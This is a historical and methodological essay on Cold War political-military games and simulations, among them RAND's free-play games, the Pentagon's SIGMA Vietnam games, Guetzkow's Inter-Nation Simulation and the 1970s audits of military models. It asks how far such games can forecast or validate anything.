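The social scientists attacked the first game for its lack of realism. The only political scientist among its players complained that it did not allow "any real political action", and Helmer conceded that this objection would be devastating if it were true. He answered that politics is a struggle for power and that the game had been full of such struggles. He added that realism, "at least in detail", had been "neither aimed for nor claimed".

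This is a reasonable reply for a game that tests a theory, and even a forecasting model can leave out detail that would not change the forecast. But Helmer had said that players must simulate other countries' reactions as closely as possible, so he needed to show that five commodities and a table of losses were enough to produce the right reactions. The game gave him no evidence of that. RAND's mathematicians concluded that the game had been educational but had yielded no definite findings about how governments would act. Helmer still came away more hopeful that a game for several players could form the basis of a useful model of international politics.

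He continued to pursue prediction but came to give experts a larger part in it. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960), Helmer, publishing under his full surname, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that fields such as medicine and most of the social sciences need special tools for prediction. They proposed the systematic use of expert judgment and "pseudoexperimentation", in which researchers run simulations and games in place of real experiments.

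In the 1954 paper proposing his and Speier's game, Goldhamer described it as an intellectual exercise and said he did not intend to develop a quick and effective test of Cold War strategies. He expected the most useful results to come from discussion, when players had to defend their intuitive decisions and so make their assumptions explicit. Bessner traces this idea to Speier's teacher Karl Mannheim, a sociologist who had wanted students in 1920s Germany to learn democratic politics by working out responses to current events in class.

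By the end of the decade, Goldhamer and Speier were claiming a little more for the game. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), they valued it for education and for suggesting problems to study, but also for testing a strategy before it is used in the real world. The claims about education are better supported, though the evidence is only what players said about their own experience. Players said that they had learned how different parts of policy fit together and what pressures officials work under, and one State Department participant was impressed enough to want the game for training. Nobody seems to have checked whether players made better judgments afterwards than colleagues who had spent the same month reading.

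The claim about testing strategies is more doubtful. When a strategy fails in a free-play game, the cause may be the strategy, the team that carried it out, the opposing team or the referees' opinion of what would happen next. The rules allowed the referees to investigate this by returning to an earlier move and playing on from there with a different one. The people and the situation would be the same, but the players would remember how the first attempt turned out. Goldhamer and Speier listed variants of the game that any thorough study of the method should test.

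Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, later found fault with both kinds of game. They called free-form games unscientific because nobody can replicate them and they yield no tangible research results. They argued that games with rigid rules often lack substance and keep players from exploring possibilities the designers did not include. Shubik and Brewer had an interest in this verdict because they were introducing their own computer game, which was meant to avoid both problems, but their criticism fits what happened at RAND. RAND's analysts eventually decided that the free-play game took too much time from their other work, though by then it had spread to MIT and Washington.

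## Crisis games at MIT and the Pentagon, 1958 to 1972

Free-play political games continued after RAND lost interest in them. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at MIT, ran them for students and officials from 1958. At the Pentagon, the Joint War Games Agency, which served the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ran them on conflicts the government was then facing, including Vietnam. Many of the players held high office or advised people who did. Researchers can also compare the Vietnam games with the war that followed.

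### Bloomfield's games

In the autumn of 1958, senior scholars and officials spent three days at Endicott House, an MIT conference centre, playing out a coup against the communist government of Poland. Bloomfield put the most people on the American, Soviet and East European teams. Because he expected the crisis to reach the United Nations, some of the ten teams represented groups of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

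In *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the US Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) explained how such a game works. The organisers keep the problem secret until play begins, then introduce it through invented press releases that start two days before the crisis. Before making any move, each team writes down its goals, its view of the situation and how it expects events to unfold. Umpires rule on the moves and describe what happens in between, so an hour of play can cover a week or a month. In one MIT game, the staff produced a newspaper every night, with imitations of famous Washington columnists.

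Players negotiating at a conference are supposed to consult a headquarters elsewhere, as real diplomats do. The rooms at Endicott House were evidently too close together for this, and foreign ministers walked between offices, holding more negotiations in a short time than any real minister could. After the game, the teams explained their strategies to one another, which most participants in such games considered the most valuable part.

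Bloomfield was most confident about using games to teach. Military officers could learn from a game how much politics and economics matter in a decision, which they rarely learn early in their careers. He also thought games could help research by exposing assumptions that planners never test, and senior scholars had told him that they learned things about their own speciality from a game. He called trying to predict the future "the ultimate temerity". He said that people are too contrary for anyone to anticipate everything they will do, and that Americans playing Russians may not react as Russians would, however well they act.

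He suggested having foreigners play their own countries, but he also saw value in having them play other countries. He once made a fiercely anti-American foreign student the US Secretary of State. Faced with the crisis, the student began to act responsibly, and finished the game with grudging admiration for the real Secretary. If a role can override a player's own opinions this much, Americans might play Russians better than Bloomfield feared. But the student may simply have done what everyone in the room expected of a Secretary of State. If Americans playing Russians likewise followed American expectations, their play would reveal little about how the Kremlin would act.

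### Pauly's 26 games

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) is the largest study of how such players treated nuclear weapons. It examines records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, in which some, but not all, of the simulated opponents had nuclear weapons. Historians seldom get to read what officials say about using nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Game files are easier to declassify because the government mainly wants to protect the data on real weapons in them, not the players' arguments. Many files include long postgame discussions in which players explained their decisions.

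Players generally decided against using nuclear weapons. To find out why, Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason. According to Ludvik (2019) in *Article Review 120*, players mentioned fear of retaliation (deterrence) in twelve games, the weapons' lack of military use in the situation (practicality) in nine, damage to the country's reputation in eight, and the precedent that nuclear use would set in only one. Ludvik gives the number for ethics as three in one place and two in another.

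These counts depend on how Pauly classified the players' remarks, and Ludvik found about a quarter of the classifications debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action they faced, and added that nobody would promise them the conflict would not escalate. Pauly counted this as deterrence, though the first point sounds like practicality.

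The reasons also overlapped. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only reason in one, SIGMA I-64. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone, so the records cannot show whether any of them would have been enough by itself.

Ludvik takes the near absence of ethical arguments as evidence against a nuclear taboo, a moral prohibition so strong that leaders hardly consider breaking it. This seems too quick, because officials debating in front of colleagues may prefer to call a weapon useless rather than wrong. Emery attributed the players' restraint in RAND's social science game to moral feeling, even though nobody seems to have made a moral argument. Counting stated reasons cannot show whether officials had unspoken moral objections, although it does show which arguments they considered respectable.

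### Restraint in play and restraint in office

No American president has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so the games broadly agree with history. That agreement means little unless the scenarios gave players a reason to use the weapons. Ludvik raises this problem about the first game in the set, POLEX I, which the appendix to Pauly's study describes only as a Polish crisis. NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops entered Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and nobody is puzzled that it did not use nuclear weapons.

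POLEX I was almost certainly the Endicott House game. In his lecture, Bloomfield classed Poland among the problems that could end a game in its first five minutes if one side had no choice but to commit its strategic forces. He also reported that such a problem need not lead to fighting if the teams faithfully copied what their governments would probably do. The game could therefore have led to war, but the players' instructions encouraged restraint, as the Soviet team's had at RAND.

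Players also know that nobody will die. This could make them reckless, or it could make restraint easier, since a player who backs down loses no territory or election. They may also hold back to keep the game going.

A game called DETEX is the best evidence that restraint was more than politeness to the organisers. The designers had made small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could, but the American players never saw how using them would deter further attacks. If these players picked up any cues about what the designers wanted, the cues should have pushed them towards using the weapons. (Orne did suspect that people sometimes resist a cue when it is too obvious.)

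Pauly's senior players were also much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s, though differences in the scenarios or the umpires may account for some of the gap. If seniority explains the rest, researchers should not use students, or surveys of the public, to estimate what officials would do. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who has repeated her own crisis games with hundreds of players, told the Hoover Institution that expertise matters less the more a game is about broad strategy, and that many undergraduates play much as senior officials do. She has also seen differences unrelated to seniority. Military officers in South America were more willing than NATO players to attack an opponent's nuclear forces early, perhaps because they had not spent decades hearing about nuclear stability.

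There is some evidence that crisis games felt like real crises. Bloomfield was astonished to see grown men forget their families and obligations while they played. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Defense Department official who had played a few months earlier in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, remarked that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". This makes it more plausible that players took their decisions seriously, but it doesn't show that they made the same decisions as they would in office. If officials learned from a game how to behave in a crisis, any later agreement between their behavior in the game and in a real crisis would also be partly an effect of the game.

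The games are reasonable evidence that American officials of the period found nuclear weapons hard to use and could explain why. Researchers cannot use the games to estimate the probability that a president would use nuclear weapons, because they would need to know how the same people decided in comparable real crises, and there were very few.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967, the Joint War Games Agency ran a series of games called SIGMA on the conflict in Southeast Asia. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that each game took almost a thousand hours of work to design and run. The teams included Blue, the American side, and Red, the communist side. A control team of referees decided what the moves achieved.

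In the first game, in 1962, the Red team said it aimed to win even if that took years, while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. The lesson drawn afterwards was that American troops sent into such a situation "will be there for some time".

SIGMA I-64 took place from 6 to 9 April 1964. The catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about fifteen players and two moves. By then the government of South Vietnam was failing, and President Lyndon Johnson had ordered the military to prepare for "graduated overt military pressure" on the North. The game examined whether air strikes on North Vietnam could save the South. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was present, recalled in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that most players were officers between lieutenant colonel and brigadier general, and that some of the Blue team firmly believed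 in victory through air power. In his account, the bombing was very destructive, but Hanoi kept up its pressure on the South. The game ended undecided, and the United States had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would damage its prestige.

Senior officials played a second game, SIGMA II-64, that September, and Ford called its outcome similarly depressing. Participants in the series included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force chief of staff, General Curtis LeMay. Kempster (1985) reports in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that General Earle Wheeler led the team that played Hanoi in one of the 1964 games. Wheeler's team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever. One of the SIGMA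 games ended after five years of simulated fighting, with 500,000 American troops in the country.

The Pentagon Papers' *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* recounts how reprisal raids on North Vietnam grew into a sustained bombing campaign in early 1965. By the end of June, Johnson was close to raising the number of American troops from 70,000 to over 200,000. The number reached about half a million by the end of 1967, and Saigon fell in 1975.

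Several officials dismissed the games. LeMay furiously claimed that SIGMA I-64 had been rigged, Bundy thought the conclusions too harsh, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, felt that the games put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. The head of the CIA, John McCone, and the Under Secretary of State, George Ball, took the games seriously, and both wrote that the games had made them more doubtful about bombing. On 5 October 1964, Ball sent his colleagues a long memorandum that, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, set out four options, including an air offensive and a political settlement. McNamara was shocked that Ball had put such doubts on paper.

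Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president. Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a study of the bombing plan in 1964, thought the president had probably read the study's results. A correct forecast might have changed nothing because, according to Johnson, policymakers felt they had no alternative to bombing. They were unwilling to accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to a communist takeover, so an official could believe bombing was likely to fail and still prefer it.

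### Scoring the SIGMA games

An account of a 2024 event at the Hoover Institution credits the games with predicting the dates of the bombing campaign and the Marines' landing at Da Nang, the deployment of half a million troops, and domestic discontent. The record is less impressive when these and other results are sorted by who supplied them.

| What came up in the games | Who supplied it | What happened | Agreement |
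|---|---|---|---|
| The United States bombs the North in gradual steps | Blue team | Sustained bombing from early 1965 | Yes, but the government was already preparing for it |
| Bombing does not stop the war in the South | Mainly referees | It did not | Yes |
| Hanoi persists and sends more troops | Red team, given the damage the referees announced | Hanoi did both | Yes |
| 500,000 American troops | Blue team or referees | About 500,000 by the end of 1967 | Yes, on the number |
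| A long war without a decision | Both teams and referees | A long war, then communist victory | In part |
| Strong opposition in the United States | Mainly referees | Strong opposition | Yes |
| China may enter if the war expands | Players' judgment | The United States never invaded the North | Untested |
| Dates of the bombing and the Da Nang landing | Scenario writers, referees or Blue team | March 1965 | Reported, but hard to credit |

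The most important result, that bombing would fail, came largely from the referees, known as the control team. Schneider explained in her interview that they decided how effective the bombing was, what the American public thought and whether the attacks made any difference to the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. In 1964, the director of one game wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. This was an expert's opinion about South Vietnam's attacks, which is a narrower claim than that American bombing would fail.

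LeMay's charge of rigging goes too far, but he had identified a real weakness, since the outcome depended on the control team's judgment. If he had run that team, the same moves might have led to Hanoi's surrender in the game. Later games with different scenarios and players produced the same result, but that is weak confirmation if their referees shared the earlier referees' opinion of air power.

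The referees and the Red team both deserve credit for being right. Wheeler's decision to escalate is more informative than the damage reports because a senior American general concluded that he would not give in if he were in Hanoi's place, although he knew that no real bombs were falling on him.

The players' own conduct would have been a poor forecast of how much public opinion would matter, so it is odd to credit them with foreseeing it. Two CIA officers who took part in SIGMA I-64 complained a week later that the game had seriously underestimated public opinion. The game's final report did warn that strong public and congressional support appeared necessary, and in 1966 the referees were still telling the American team that the public might matter more than the team had assumed.

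The dates and troop numbers raise a different problem. SIGMA I-64 had two moves, and the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes a game with three. A game with so few moves can cover years of war only if the referees narrate most of it. A date that a scenario writer picked to start the story is not a finding, and even a date the American team chose may only reflect what its members knew of current plans.

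Officials could also learn without a game that bombing would probably fail. Ford dates the report of Robert Johnson's group to 19 March 1964, almost three weeks before SIGMA I-64. (Kempster describes a late-summer game as part of that study, which does not fit this date.) Intelligence officers from three departments had concluded, by ordinary analysis, that North Vietnam cared more about controlling the South than about its own factories, that it would escalate in response to escalation, and that the United States would then struggle to find a graceful way out. SIGMA I-64 may have made their argument more vivid, but the intelligence agencies were also well represented on its teams, so its agreement with them is hardly independent evidence.

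### Why remembered successes are not a track record

The Vietnam games are the famous ones, but the Joint War Games Agency usually ran three or four games a year for senior officials alone, or about twenty on various subjects over the six years of the SIGMA series. Each contained many events that could later have seemed prophetic. If twenty games each produced ten specific events, and each event had only a 5% chance of happening in reality, about ten of the 200 would happen by luck. Someone who remembered only those ten would think the games were remarkably accurate.

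Bloomfield recalled that players in RAND's 1956 game had anticipated the withdrawal of some Soviet troops from Germany, a quarrel in NATO over using force against Egypt, and rapid progress in Soviet technology. He called such anticipations startling but did not list what else the players had expected, which weakens his examples as evidence. He concluded that "uncertainty lingers" about whether games can predict.

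Officials' decisions also bias which games can be scored. The warning from SIGMA was that Hanoi would persist if the United States bombed, and it could be checked only because officials went ahead with the bombing. Warnings known to have come true will therefore be mostly ones that officials ignored, while false alarms that they heeded will be missing from the list of failures.

Scoring would be fairer if gamers wrote down in advance a definite event, a deadline and a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Suppose one kind of game ends as reality does 80% of the time. Someone who treats every game result as certain scores 0 when the game matches reality and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.20. Someone who gives each result a probability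 of 80% scores 0.04 and 0.64 in those cases, for an average of 0.16. But the second person needs a complete record of the games, including the misses, to know that the figure is 80%.

The written expectations that Bloomfield collected before each game could have started such a record. He also suggested the right comparisons, in which several groups would play the same problem at once, a committee would discuss it around a table, and "one mad genius in a closet" would try to work it out alone. If the committee or the genius did as well as the players, the game would have added nothing to the forecast.

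Incomplete records make it hard to do this in retrospect. In the 1960s, stenographers often took down what players said. Later reports are usually polished summaries for the organisation that paid for the game, and Schneider suspects that embarrassing remarks are among the things that disappear. (The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, later commissioned reviews of military gaming.)

Many gamers have stopped claiming to predict. Schneider told the Hoover audience that a game's quality should not be judged by whether it gets the future right. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a report from a professional working group, gives a working definition of validity that requires a game to suit its sponsor's objectives, play to follow the design, reporting to be honest and complete, and the sponsor to accept the game as valid. The group calls these conditions necessary but insufficient. None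 of them involves comparing the game with real events, and under the last, LeMay's anger could count against SIGMA's validity.

### Levine against Schelling and Jones

In a series of RAND memos in 1964, the year of the two best-known SIGMA games, Robert Levine attacked crisis games, and Schelling and William Jones defended them. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) reports that the drafts circulated through RAND's internal mail. Levine thought the issues were still relevant 27 years later and had RAND publish the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

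Levine objected mainly that playing a scenario makes it feel real. A group that has spent days playing one plausible crisis may come to think it probable, while the crises it never played remain abstract. He also objected that games combine "ersatz history", a scenario that departs from present events, with "ersatz people", players who differ from the leaders they represent. Either could distort the outcome, so he doubted that games were a good way even to generate hypotheses. He also expected officials to read a game's result as a confirmed conclusion if the wording allowed it, even when the result was not evidence.

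Jones answered the point about history by saying that a designer could start from that morning's newspaper and add only the weapons of a few years later, since disputes such as those between Israel and its neighbours, or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, were likely to last. He said only that he knew worse ways to decide what forces the country would need, such as preparing to fight the last war again. This is a fair defence of the scenarios, but it doesn't address the problem with the players.

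Schelling defended gaming on the grounds that a game has at least two groups making decisions, neither of which knows what the other is planning. This can produce real misunderstandings, bluffs and threats, which a single analyst or cooperative team cannot. He compared the problem to a drawing with a hidden face. The artist put the face there, so he has to show the drawing to someone else to learn how hard it is to find. Similarly, a government that means a naval blockade as a limited warning cannot tell from its own intentions whether the other side will see it that way.

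Schelling later made the argument more generally in a 1987 essay, which *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. However rigorous or imaginative a person is, he wrote, he cannot list "the things that would never occur to him". That is true by definition, but it does not show that anyone needs a game, since a colleague may also think of what the analyst missed. Schelling's stronger argument is that games can produce misunderstandings between teams, because people who share all their information cannot really misread one another. Even then, an American who misreads an American signal shows only that the signal is ambiguous. Moscow might have understood it, or misread it differently.

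Levine and Schelling were mostly defending different claims, and both can be right. Schelling needed a game only to show that something could happen, while Levine worried that people would treat it as likely or proven. Ball did what Levine feared when he asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks after a war game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Ball was right that bombing would be ineffective, but a few days of play under referees who doubted air power had not demonstrated it.

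Bloomfield's students gave a good example of what Schelling meant. In a 1958 game, they had French settlers and soldiers in Algeria rebel, and the umpires questioned whether the move was plausible. The real rebellion came soon afterwards. The students had thought of something the umpires would probably have left off their own list, but nobody could have told from the game, before the real rebellion, that this was the move to take seriously.

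## Simulated nations and the official audits of gaming, 1958 to 1979

The best-known SIGMA result, that bombing would not work, came largely from the referees. Harold Guetzkow, a political scientist at Northwestern University, wanted to leave less to judgment during play. From 1958 he and his colleagues developed the Inter-Nation Simulation, in which people lead invented nations while formulas written beforehand determine much of the result of their decisions. Since the formulas stay the same, a researcher can run the simulation again with new players, or change one feature and see what difference it makes.

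RAND had told its Soviet team to act as the Soviet government would, so the team's play depended on what Americans believed about that government. A student who leads an invented country has no particular government to imitate, so he or she has to respond to the situation.

### One decision period

A run had several periods of about an hour each. Typically one player headed a nation's government, another handled foreign affairs, and a third was out of office and trying to get in. The leaders divided their nation's output among consumption, arms and investment. They exchanged written messages with other leaders and could trade, form alliances or go to war.

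Leaders needed the support of their "validators", the people who could remove them, such as voters or a ruling party. Nobody played the validators. One formula calculated their satisfaction with the nation's living standards and security, and another used that satisfaction to calculate the leaders' chance of staying in office. Satisfaction affected that chance less in nations whose leaders could safely ignore the public.

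Here is one period with simplified formulas and invented numbers. A nation produces 100 units and has 50 units of arms left from earlier periods, while its rival has 100 units of arms. The nation's leaders have been spending 70 units on consumption, 20 on arms and 10 on investment, and are thinking of moving 10 units from consumption to arms. The validators score consumption and security out of 10, and their satisfaction is the average of the two scores.

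| | Usual budget | More arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Consumption** | 70 | 60 |
| **New arms** | 20 | 30 |
| **Investment** | 10 | 10 |
| **Total arms (rival has 100)** | 70 | 80 |
| **Consumption score** | 6 | 4 |
| **Security score** | 7 | 8 |
| **Satisfaction** | 6.5 | 6 |
| **Chance of staying in office, if leaders are answerable** | 65% | 60% |
| **Chance of staying in office, if leaders are hard to remove** | 96.5% | 96% |

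Each point of satisfaction raises an answerable leader's chance of staying in office by ten percentage points. A leader who is hard to remove starts with a 90% chance and gains one percentage point for each point of satisfaction. Buying the extra arms therefore lowers the answerable leader's chance by five percentage points and the other leader's by half a percentage point.

After the leaders choose, the staff draw a random number to determine whether those leaders stay in office, add the investment to the nation's productive capacity, and begin the next period with the new totals. The rival's leaders may respond to the extra arms by buying more themselves. The formulas allow an arms race, but whether one happens depends on the players.

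### Replaying the summer of 1914

In the summer of 1961, Charles and Margaret Hermann, who worked with Guetzkow, tried to reproduce the crisis that led to the First World War. Hermann and Hermann (1967), *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, describes the two runs, which the US Navy paid for. Students led five nations that stood for Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. The Hermanns gave them a disguised history of the period, statements of their nations' policies and disguised versions of real diplomatic messages from 1914. They removed all explicit geography because a map of Europe would have given the case away.

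The Hermanns chose leaders partly by influence rather than rank. For France they included Philippe Berthelot, a foreign ministry official, because the president and premier were away in Russia and the acting foreign minister was a novice who relied on him. For Austria-Hungary they left out Emperor Franz Joseph, because age and illness had reduced his influence. They included Conrad, the chief of the general staff, partly because more material was available on him than on the other key figures. They then analysed writings by and about each leader for personality traits, and used personality tests to find students who resembled the leaders.

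The matching was rough. Nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same traits in the same texts, and the Hermanns called the selected traits tentative. They would also have needed groups of deliberately mismatched students to learn whether the matching affected play.

Two runs could not have shown much about the simulation's validity. Suppose the crisis of 1914 had a 60% chance of ending in a general war, and the simulation reproduced this chance perfectly. Both runs would then end in war 36% of the time, exactly one would 48% of the time, and neither would 16% of the time. Either a perfect simulation or a poor one could easily produce any of these results. The Hermanns said that two runs could only illustrate what a larger programme might do, and that they were examining a way to evaluate simulations, not directly validating this one. They had hesitated to publish, but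 other writers were already discussing the runs.

Whether a simulation matches history also depends on how closely play has to follow events. In 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it and ordered it again the next day, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. A simulation might produce a war between the two alliances without any of these steps, or it might reproduce most of them and not lead to that war.

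The Hermanns therefore compared patterns as well as events. Coders rated the hostility and the perceptions of military capability in the players' messages, with agreement of 0.82 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This gives a researcher many messages to analyse instead of one outcome per run, although messages from the same run are hardly independent. In one test on the historical data from 1914, the political scientist Dina Zinnes had included Serbia as well as the five powers, and her result was not statistically significant. Serbia was at the centre of the crisis, so a pattern that depends on leaving it out is a doubtful standard for a simulation. The Hermanns also measured the players' own maps of their imaginary world, with ambiguous results.

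Disguising the case did not fully work. In a questionnaire, six of the nine messengers who carried notes between the players reported a similarity to the First World War. Most players ticked several historical situations from a list, so it is hard to tell how many had really recognised this one. The list itself may have suggested the answer, and the Hermanns did not ask when the resemblance had occurred to people. Late in one run, a messenger seems to have pointed it out to several players. (Language models present the same difficulty when researchers have them replay the world wars, as Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) did in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, since the models have learned from text about those wars.)

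Recognition could bias the result in either direction. A student who knows how July 1914 ended may repeat the historical decisions or try hard to avoid that outcome. Recognition in the last hour could not have affected earlier moves, so the Hermanns could have limited the bias by asking an open question after each period and separating the moves made before recognition from those made after it.

### Where a match comes from

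Zinnes avoided much of this problem by testing the same hypotheses about hostility on documents from 1914 and on messages from simulation runs that nobody had designed to resemble 1914. The players were not replaying 1914 and so could not copy it, which makes agreement on a general pattern more informative than in the Hermanns' runs.

In a 1968 paper, Guetzkow discussed the correspondence between simulations and what he called "realities." In *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, Thorson (1974) considered this paper one of the two most important among more than a dozen works on the simulation's validity. He also called the project's persistent concern with validation one of its great strengths.

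But a match between the simulation and the world may come from the formulas. Suppose answerable leaders in the simulation buy fewer arms than the others, and international statistics show the same pattern. In the example above, the formula penalises answerable leaders ten times as heavily for the same budget, so players who only want to stay in office will tend to produce this pattern. The match would then support the formula without showing that the players behave like real leaders. Scholars also drew the formulas from their reading about international relations, so some agreement with the world may only reflect what they already knew.

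A match may also come from the players' prior knowledge. American students in the early 1960s had grown up with two hostile nuclear alliances. Put in charge of one of two armed blocs, they might behave as they thought blocs behave, even if the countries had invented names.

Researchers can answer the first objection by testing what the formulas contribute. They can keep the formulas and replace the players' decisions with random ones, or keep the players and change the formulas. If a pattern survives random decisions, the players were not needed to produce it. Thorson stresses that an explicit model makes such changes easy, and several researchers had built variants of Guetzkow's simulation by 1974. This is a good reply, but it only helps with a particular result if someone makes the comparison for that result.

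The reply to the objection about players' prior knowledge is that real leaders have it too. They read newspapers and remember earlier crises, so players with no ideas about politics would be less realistic. This reply works for an imaginary future crisis but not for 1914, because students may know the outcome and the leaders could not. Students may also hold beliefs about diplomacy that diplomats don't share. Robert Noel, who helped develop the simulation, reported in an account of two early runs that former foreign service officers and academics wanted much more detailed information than college students did.

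Thorson defines a simulation by the real system it stands for, the representation of that system, and the rules by which the representation operates. Changing any one of these produces a different simulation, although writers often used the same name for all the versions. Even convincing evidence that one version resembles 1914 therefore does not validate another version used to study the spread of nuclear weapons.

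Martin Shubik, an economist at Yale, and Garry Brewer, a political scientist at RAND, gave the harshest assessment. Their *Reviews of Selected Books and Articles on Gaming and Simulation* (1972) called the simulation imaginative but "testimony to our general scientific ignorance about international relations". They wrote that nobody had yet done the difficult and expensive work of developing and validating its theory. Noel had admitted that its development involved "an empiricism of the rawest kind". Shubik and Brewer also complained that supporters cited students' enthusiasm as evidence of its value for teaching, without showing what the students had learned. Thorson, a friendlier critic, had seen a few studies comparing it with ordinary teaching methods, and none found it clearly better.

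Thorson's account of the validity studies makes the verdict on validation look a little severe. But Shubik and Brewer also asked whether the same money and staff would have achieved more with a very small simulation, a mathematical model or better histories. Even many matches between the simulation and the world would not settle this, because a simpler method might have matched the world just as often.

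### Auditing the Pentagon's models

These reviews were part of a wider evaluation that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned from RAND in 1970. Shubik, Brewer and Savage (1972) write in *The Literature of Gaming, Simulation, and Model-Building* that the evaluation's specific aim was to assess how useful gaming was for military and political policymaking. They graded publications from excellent to bad and settled each grade by discussion among themselves.

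Shubik and Brewer worked with Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, on the part of the evaluation reported in *Models, Simulations, and Games* (1972). They identified about 450 active military models, simulations and games and sent a 70-page questionnaire to the people who knew most about 135 of them. They received 132 usable replies. A reply took more than ten hours on average, and a few people reported needing as many as 70.

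Very few of the 132 resembled the games discussed so far. Only 14 were games with human players, and only one had international politics as its main purpose. Most were computer models for evaluating weapons or deciding what forces to buy. The auditors had asked the armed services for data on their war games and found that the services hardly played any. Political games received most of the publicity, but they seldom cost more than $10,000 each, apart from the participants' time. Shubik and Brewer estimated that the Pentagon had invested $130 million to $140 million in its whole active inventory.

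| What respondents reported | Share of the 132 |
|---|---|
| Documentation is excellent or very good | 42% |
| Another site could generally take over the model | 18% |
| Builders used several accepted methods to check the input data | About 14% |
| Nobody checked the input data, or the respondent did not know or reply | 29% |
| Nobody did a sensitivity test | 45% |
| Outsiders had reviewed the model | 49% |

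A sensitivity test varies a model's inputs to see how much the results change. If a small change in a missile's assumed accuracy changes who wins a simulated war, users need to know this before they rely on the result.

The first two rows of the table suggest that respondents overrated their own documentation, since good documentation should make a model fairly easy to transfer. Shubik and Brewer thought the documentation was considerably worse than the replies indicated. Their sample favoured large and heavily used models, and Army models that a review committee had recently examined, so the figures may also make the rest of the inventory look better than it was.

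None of these checks establishes external validity. A model can use accurate figures for the speed of a tank and still predict the wrong winner of a battle. The checks are still useful, because an outsider who cannot obtain or understand a model cannot compare its results with events. Of the 65 models that outsiders had reviewed, 35 had publicly available documentation. Shubik and Brewer rated the data checks as moderate or high in quality for 15 of those 35 and for 19 of the other 30, so the better-checked models were often harder for others to examine.

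Shubik and Brewer sometimes claimed more than their data showed. They reported a decline in outside review, from 59% of the models begun in 1966 and 1967 to 39% of those begun in 1971 and 1972, but the newest models had existed for only a few months, which left less time for review. They also wrote that nearly half of the models had never led to a briefing, although respondents reported no briefings for only 15 models and did not know the number for another 56.

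They called for better documentation, proper cost accounting, more basic research and outside review under professional standards. They also suggested that the Pentagon might stop paying for new studies until someone had evaluated the existing ones. The people responsible for the models disliked much of this. About 57% thought external review boards would do harm, and only one respondent considered them highly useful. Many said it would be impossible to find enough qualified reviewers, a reasonable worry for specialised models. Others insisted they could do all the necessary review themselves.

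A colleague half-jokingly suggested to Shubik and Brewer that "validation is a happy customer". They feared this was close to the truth, because a model that supports what its sponsor already wants will attract more funding whether or not it is accurate.

### Brewer on games as forecasts

In *Gaming*, a paper for a conference on forecasting in international relations, Brewer (1974) turned from weapons models to prediction and argued that games generally cannot identify the single most likely outcome of a situation, including its time and magnitude. They are better suited to exploring contingencies. A planner may want to prepare for an unlikely blockade because it would be disastrous, while a forecaster only wants to know how likely it is.

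Brewer blamed many bad forecasts on simplifications that users forget. Designers often leave out obstructive institutions or let players use resources more efficiently than a government could, so a policy that works in the game may be impossible to carry out. They also tend to make opposing sides symmetrical. In talks about reducing forces in Europe, one Soviet division might look equivalent to one American division. But a Soviet division withdrawn from Poland would only have to cross a border, while an American division withdrawn from West Germany would end up about 4,000 miles away.

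He also objected to drawing conclusions about institutions from the behaviour of a few individuals, and cited as an example a study that used the Inter-Nation Simulation. Two or three students can decide in a minute to increase arms spending, but a real government needs the agreement of ministries and armed services with conflicting interests. A formula for the leaders' popularity does not represent that process.

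Brewer recommended routinely comparing past games with later international events to see how well the games had forecast them. If games repeatedly went wrong because of the same assumption about how an opponent makes decisions, designers could correct it. This recommendation is compatible with his view that strict empirical validation is out of place when people use games to explore possibilities, if the comparison tests the assumptions inside a game and not only its final outcome. For example, a game about an invasion that never happened can still be wrong about how quickly the opponent would mobilise.

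Brewer himself had made only what he called a rather unsystematic comparison of this kind. He also praised a 1968 scenario by Harvey DeWeerd that forecast five years of events in the Middle East with striking accuracy. This is another remembered success, with no count of DeWeerd's misses to set against it. It is also weak evidence for gaming, because DeWeerd wrote the scenario for others to use in a simulation, so the forecast was his and not the players'.

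Brewer also complained that almost nobody knew how much a scenario affected the result of a game. He suggested comparing teams that all received the same scenario with teams whose scenarios reflected their differing perceptions of one another, or contained distracting information. Such experiments would have helped in interpreting the SIGMA games, where it is difficult to separate the players' decisions from the story the organisers gave them.

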